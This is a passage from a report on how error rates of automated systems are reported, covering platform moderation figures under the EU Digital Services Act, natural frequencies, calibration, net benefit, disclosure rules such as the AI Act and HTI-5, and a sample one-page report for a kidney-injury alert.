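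The centre's overall rate also depends on which decisions it counts. It found against the platform in 59 percent of the cases it could review. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those cases would raise the rate to 88 percent. The centre leaves them out, which is fairer to the platforms because those cases were not decided on their merits, but a platform could then lower its overturn rate by withholding the content in its weakest cases. The centre does not allege in its report that any platform has done so.

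The hate speech figure covers errors that accuracy figures based on removals leave out. In 1,006 cases, platforms had left up reported posts that the centre judged to break the platform's own rules. The campaigners and users who brought these disputes probably chose clear cases, so 70 percent is not the share of all reported hate speech that platforms wrongly leave up. The cases do show that platforms miss violations even after a complaint, and they give regulators actual posts to examine.

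The rate can vary widely depending on which cases are selected and who judges them, as TikTok's own appeals show. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok received 221,090 appeals from users who had reported content, and removed 12,976 items after these appeals. That is about 6 percent, compared with the centre's 63 percent for content left up on several platforms. TikTok warns that appeals and outcomes from one quarter don't match exactly, but timing can't explain a tenfold difference.

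### Reports that disagree with the platforms' records

The Act also requires platforms to record each moderation decision that restricts a user, and the reasons for it, in a public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with 630 million of these records from the second half of 2025 and found substantial inconsistencies for all eight platforms.

The totals Facebook and Instagram reported for actions taken on their own initiative under their terms differed by less than 8 percent from those in the database. TikTok reported 259 million such actions, while the database held 169 million. YouTube reported about 30 million on users' content, but the database held about 170,000.

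The records of automation were also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation, but nearly all its database entries described human detection followed by a partly automated decision. X marked almost all of its entries as involving no automation, which the researchers call implausible because X had made the decisions on the day the content appeared.

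These labels affect the error rates because a platform must decide which decisions were automated before it can calculate how many of them were wrong. If a platform classes a decision as partly human, it may be able to exclude any mistake in that decision from the automated total. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms interpret "solely automated" differently and that separate teams often prepare the reports and the database entries.

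The breakdown by language was also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content.

In TikTok's report for the end of 2023, the error rate ranged from 0.4 percent in Slovakia to 2.8 percent in Greece. Figures by country can't show whether TikTok's software handles Greek badly, because people in Greece also post in English and post videos without words. Error rates by language would be better evidence.

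The researchers also scored the quality of each platform's reporting. X tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest report score, 4.67 out of 5, but received 1 out of 5 for its database entries. The scores involve some judgement and measure completeness, consistency and correct formatting. The researchers did not check whether the platforms' precision and recall figures were correct, which would require access to the posts.

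### Who has used the figures

TikTok presented its 99.2 percent figure under the words "Strong accuracy against violative content". Its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*, written for businesses, repeats the claim of strong accuracy and cites the EU report for it. When the figure fell to 97.6 percent, TikTok called it "a high degree of precision". An advertiser could easily assume that a figure in a legally required report has a legal definition, or that an official has checked it.

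Examples of regulators using an error rate are harder to find. The Act sets no maximum error rate. Answering a question to the Commission about changes in TikTok's moderation, Virkkunen (2025) wrote in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Act has no specific rules on resources for moderation, and pointed to platforms' duty to enforce their rules diligently and to users' right to complain. The preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025 concerned complaint systems and researchers' access to data, not the accuracy of moderation. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives the volume of decisions as its example of what people can now compare.

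According to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* (2026), the Commission uses the 50 million reversals of platform decisions to support its argument that the Act is not a tool of censorship. They show that many users got a decision changed, but some platforms already allowed appeals before the Act, so not every reversal can be attributed to it. The figure could also be evidence that platforms remove too much.

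So far, the duty to publish an error rate has done more to give platforms an official number than to inform regulators. Hughes, a representative of Appeals Centre Europe, told Courthouse News that the centre can point to patterns, but that regulators must decide when these become "an issue for systemic compliance".

The common template is still an improvement on the old reports, which let TikTok choose a measure that made its error rate look small. The template required both precision and recall, and some of the recall figures were unflattering, including 52 percent for Facebook and 0.15 percent for YouTube. Regulators can now ask both companies how they calculated these figures and what happened to the posts their software missed.

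Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against formal rules before publication. With a rule that accuracy can't be lower than precision plus recall minus 100 percent, the software would have rejected Snapchat's figures. It would still have accepted TikTok's recall, because someone has to read the method behind that number to find out what it measures.

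## Reporting methods that show or hide remaining error

TikTok reported a recall of 93.8 percent under the Digital Services Act, but a regulator could not tell from that figure how many rule-breaking posts the company had missed. A good report lets readers work out how many errors to expect, what kind they are and who they affect. It also helps someone deciding a single case to judge whether that case may be one of the errors. The table compares common reporting methods on these points.

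| What the reader gets | Number of errors | Kind of error | Who bears them | Whether this case may be one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Total only | No | No | Average for all cases |
| AUROC | No | No | No | No |
| Wrong flags per 100 flags | Among flags | False positives only | No | Average for all flags |
| False positives and misses at the threshold in use | Yes | Yes | No | Average for flags and for the rest |
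| The same, by group and with intervals | Yes, with a range | Yes | Yes | Average for the group |
| Calibrated probability for each case | Yes, by adding them up | Yes | Only if split by group | Yes |
| Description of typical failures | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the case fits |

### Natural frequencies

Suppose 1 percent of the women at a screening have breast cancer, mammograms detect 80 percent of cancers, and 9.6 percent of women without cancer also test positive. Few people can work out from these figures how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* restates the problem in natural frequencies, whole-number counts that keep each group's real size. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 positive results, or about 8 percent, are correct.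 The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add and divide.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems like this in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. According to a later review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 48 percent answered correctly with natural frequencies and 22 percent with probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians who read frequencies answered correctly 46 percent of the time. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers answered correctly 39 percent of the time with frequencies and 20 percent with percentages.

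A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found a similar gain but much lower scores. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the meta-analysis's averages as 24 percent correct with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. In the paper's own experiment, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation, which suggests one reason why three-quarters of people still fail with natural frequencies.

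These low scores matter less for a report than they may seem to, because people in the experiments had to calculate the answer, while a report can state that about 8 of every 100 positive mammograms come from women with cancer. The experiments therefore do not test whether stating the answer leads to better decisions.

A count can also mislead if it uses an unhelpful total. London's police could truthfully report 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. That is a natural frequency, but it has the same weakness as their percentage. "Of every 100 people on the list, 10 are not militants" is much more informative, though it leaves out the militants the system missed.

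### Both kinds of error, measured again when conditions change

Neither the false negative rate nor the false positive rate means much without the other, because a system that flags everyone has no false negatives. Van Calster and colleagues therefore object to targets such as finding at least 90 percent of cancers. The threshold needed to meet such a target, and with it the number of false positives, can differ greatly between models or populations.

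If a hospital changes the threshold, its staff can recalculate both error rates in minutes if somebody kept the scores and correct answers from the last test. A change in population is harder to handle. If the base rate in the screening example fell from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and nothing else changed, the share of flags that were correct would drop from 8.3 to 4.3 percent. Sensitivity and specificity may also change, and staff would need new cases with known answers to measure by how much.

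Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice that such a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group. At a base rate of 1 percent, that means finding the right answer for 10,000 to 20,000 people. Checking a sample of flags takes far less work, which helps explain why organisations so often publish precision without a miss rate. In the screening example, the system missed 100 ill people among the 89,200 it did not flag, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 unflagged people would expect to find about one miss.

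### Intervals and subgroups

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the sample but not for wrong labels or a population that has changed since the test, so the true error rate can easily lie outside it.

Reporting results by group shows which groups the errors affect most. Suppose a system produces 1,000 flags and 100 are wrong. One group receives 800 of the flags, of which 40 are wrong, and another receives 200, of which 60 are wrong. The groups' error rates are 5 and 30 percent, so the overall figure of 10 percent describes neither. The smaller group's rate is also less certain, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the larger group. Regulators often worry most about small groups, so a developer may have to test more of their members than a random sample would include.

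### Calibration and typical failures

An average accuracy figure is of limited help to someone deciding about one person. A calibrated probability helps more, because a doctor can treat a flag at 95 percent differently from one at 30 percent. A manager can also use these probabilities to estimate the number of errors. If ten flagged people each have a 70 percent probability, about three of the flags will be wrong.

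Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. At the lowest, a model's average predicted probability matches the overall share of patients who have the outcome. The second level also requires that the probabilities are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too cautious. The third is calibration in the usual sense, where, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% probability have the outcome. The highest level requires this for every combination of patient characteristics, which the researchers consider practically unachievable. A probability that is right on average can still be wrong for a patient with an unusual history.

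They recommend showing calibration as a plot of predicted against observed risk, because single-number summaries don't show whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, gave probabilities that were too low across nearly the whole range. Its developers had used patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the test used women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

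Calibration is not enough. A program that gave all 100,000 people in the screening example a probability of 1 percent would pass the third level but would not help anyone find the people who are ill. Many systems also produce scores that are not probabilities. Lavender, for example, reportedly gave ratings from 1 to 100, and an officer could not interpret a rating of 80 until someone had tested the ratings against known cases.

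A list of typical failures can help with the unusual cases that averages hide. To be useful, each entry has to name something the user can observe. A nurse can act on a warning that a sepsis score is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, but "performance may vary" gives her nothing to check. One of Lavender's users said that most mistakes arose because the target had given his phone to someone else, which an officer could have looked for. The best experimental support comes from the apartment-price study, where people who saw the formula no longer did worse than those who didn't when a message pointed out the unusual apartment, but this is one result from one artificial task. A list can't include failures that nobody has discovered, so the system may still be wrong about a case that matches nothing on it.

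### Net benefit

A manager choosing between two systems may find that one misses fewer cases and the other has fewer false positives. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006, combines the two errors using an explicit weight:

*Net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)*

*n* is the number of people tested and *p* is the threshold probability at which the doctor would act. At the surgeons' 10 percent threshold, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive (0.1/0.9).

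Van Calster and colleagues compared ADNEX with a recalibrated version, whose probabilities they had corrected to fit the 894 women in the test. The table gives results for both versions at the 10 percent threshold, and for a policy of giving everyone advanced surgery. The counts for the recalibrated version are calculated from its published rates.

| | Original | Recalibrated | Advanced surgery for everyone |
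|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer who get advanced surgery | 414 | 427 | 434 |
| Women with cancer whom the model misses | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Women who get it unnecessarily | 164 | 269 | 460 |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% | 48.5% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.428 |

For the original model, the sum is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. The recalibrated version finds 13 more cancers but leads to 105 more unnecessary operations. At nine unnecessary operations to one cancer found, those operations offset about 12 of the 13 cancers, so the two versions are practically tied. The recalibrated version's accuracy is ten points lower because accuracy treats an unnecessary operation as being as bad as a missed cancer.

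Comparing a model with simple policies can be even more useful. The original model's net benefit is about 0.014 higher than that of operating on everyone, which is equivalent to roughly 130 fewer unnecessary operations per 1,000 women, with no more missed cancers. In the screening example, the 90 percent accurate system has a net benefit of −0.002 at the same weights, compared with zero for flagging nobody, so by this measure it does more harm than good.

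Net benefit has weaknesses as a headline figure. Few people have an intuitive sense of what 0.443 means, and changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. The formula also adds up gains and harms across everyone. This suits surgery, where any patient might or might not need the operation, but it suits moderation and targeting less well, because people those systems wrongly flag may gain nothing from the correct decisions.

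### Which measures statisticians recommend

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the distribution of the model's probabilities among people with and without the condition for every medical prediction model. They advise against several common measures, including accuracy.

Their main objection is that these measures are "improper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can have a better expected score than one with the correct probabilities. In the ADNEX comparison, for example, accuracy fell by ten points when the probabilities improved, and F1, a popular average of precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.76. F1 also ignores true negatives, so it does not count healthy people correctly spared an operation. The area under the precision-recall curve has the same flaw, and it changes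 with the base rate.

The statisticians would allow precision and sensitivity only as optional additions to the recommended set. That is good advice for people who build and compare models, because selecting a model by its precision can mislead them. But a ward manager who received only the recommended set would have to work out how many alerts a day to expect and how many would be false. Overseers need those counts to understand the system in use, even if nobody should adopt them as a target.

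### What the rules require

Medical researchers have checklists for reporting AI studies. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models, and STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Many journals ask researchers to follow such checklists, but the checklists are not legally binding and do not apply to advertising.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, but the provider chooses the metrics. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for particular groups. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU country's army could use a program like Lavender without any of these disclosures.

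These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review reports that the deadline for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement and employment, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. Those standards could still narrow the choice of metrics.

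The United States is removing a similar requirement. Its health department certifies the patient-records software that more than 96 percent of hospitals use, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, and how well it performs.

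A new rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, HTI-5, abolishes the model card and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. Its main effective date is December 28, 2026, according to a review by Congress's auditors (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The department first proposed dropping 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria (reported by the law firm Covington, 2026), but the final rule dropped only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

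According to Nonalgorithmic, the department justified the proposal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That reply is convincing, since a nurse on a night shift can't renegotiate a contract or change a threshold. Many of these tools also do not go through FDA review. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, although a small hospital may have little leverage over a large vendor.

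| Rule | What it requires | Who defines an error |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | A description of the reference standard, and a table of test results against it | The researchers, who must explain their choice |
| TRIPOD+AI | A definition of the outcome, and performance with intervals, including for key groups | The researchers, who must explain their choice |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | The provider, unless standards narrow the choice |
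| US model card, until December 28, 2026 | Validation, performance, known risks and other details | The developer |

None of these rules sets a standard definition of error, and neither does the Digital Services Act or the Texas settlement with Pieces. A standard definition would make figures easier to compare, but it could also produce the "uniform errors" that the British actuaries feared. For sepsis, regulators would have to choose among at least three definitions already in official or research use.

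Regulators could instead require the four counts from the table of outcomes, and a statement of who supplied the right answers and which cases went into the test. STARD-AI already asks researchers for such a table. Readers could calculate accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity from the four counts, so these figures could not contradict one another the way Snapchat's did.

### Objections to fuller reports

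Readers can have too much information. In the apartment-price experiments, extra detail seems to have distracted people from an obvious mistake. Clinicians rarely opened the model cards, which suggests a similar problem. This is a good reason to give front-line staff one or two counts and a short list of failures, and to send the remaining detail to the people who buy and monitor the system.

Armies have reason to keep their error rates secret. An enemy who knew that a cardboard box could defeat a recognition system, as one did in the test with the Marines, would use one. But commanders, military lawyers and legislators with security clearance could still see the figures. Outsiders can't find mistakes in secret figures, though. Insiders may not correct them either, judging by the NSA's SKYNET summary slide, which listed a better ranking score than the final test had produced.

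Platforms that publish detailed error rates could also help people evade detection. A scammer who learned that a company misses most scams in Hungarian could switch to that language. Platforms could share such details with regulators in confidence. Other figures are less risky to publish. Meta's precision for hate speech removals, for example, would not show anyone how to word a post to avoid detection.

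A harder objection to answer is that better understanding may not change behaviour. In the speed-dating experiment, confidence scores changed what people believed about a model's predictions but hardly affected whether they followed those predictions. According to the officers, the Israeli army knew that about one in ten of the names on Lavender's lists was wrong and used the lists anyway, so a clearer report would not have stopped that decision.

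A report can affect what an organisation does if someone has to act on it, such as by pausing a system when false positives pass an agreed limit. The organisation also has to keep checking the system. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare trial in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 of every 100 requests, and human review raised this to 84, so reviewers approved more than half of those the AI had not. These reversals were not all errors, since the AI may have been meant to pass doubtful requests to a person, and they cannot be used to judge whether the 62 approvals were correct. But because they come from routine review, they do not depend on which patients chose to appeal. The public learned of them because a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued for the records.

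### A sample report

Imagine a hospital program that warns doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Its developer tests it on 20,000 admissions, in which 800 patients develop the condition. The headline is:

*The kidney alert is 94 percent accurate.*

An alert that never went off would be 96 percent accurate on the same patients. A fuller report could fit on one page.

| | |
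|---|---|
| Purpose | Warns of kidney injury within 48 hours when the estimated probability reaches 15 percent |
| False alarms | 64 of every 100 alerts (95 percent interval 61 to 66) |
| Misses | 35 of every 100 patients who develop kidney injury (32 to 38) |
| Misses by ward | Surgical: 55 of every 100 (48 to 62). Medical: 28 of every 100 (25 to 32) |
| Full counts | 520 correct alerts, 920 false alarms, 280 misses, 18,280 patients correctly left alone |
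| Reliability of scores | Scores from 15 to 40 percent match what happened. Higher scores are too high: they implied 320 cases among 400 patients, and 260 occurred |
| Typical failures | Misses injury that starts before the first blood test after surgery. Gives false alarms for patients with long-standing kidney disease |
| Right answers | Repeat blood tests. 1,200 patients had no repeat test and count as healthy, so the alert may have missed more cases |
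| Weighting | The threshold accepts up to 17 false alarms for every 3 correct alerts. Net benefit is 0.018, against zero for no alert |
| Next test | By June 2027, or sooner if the software, threshold or wards change |

With this report, the hospital could keep the alert on its medical wards and order earlier blood tests after surgery, steps it would have no reason to consider if it saw only the 94 percent figure.
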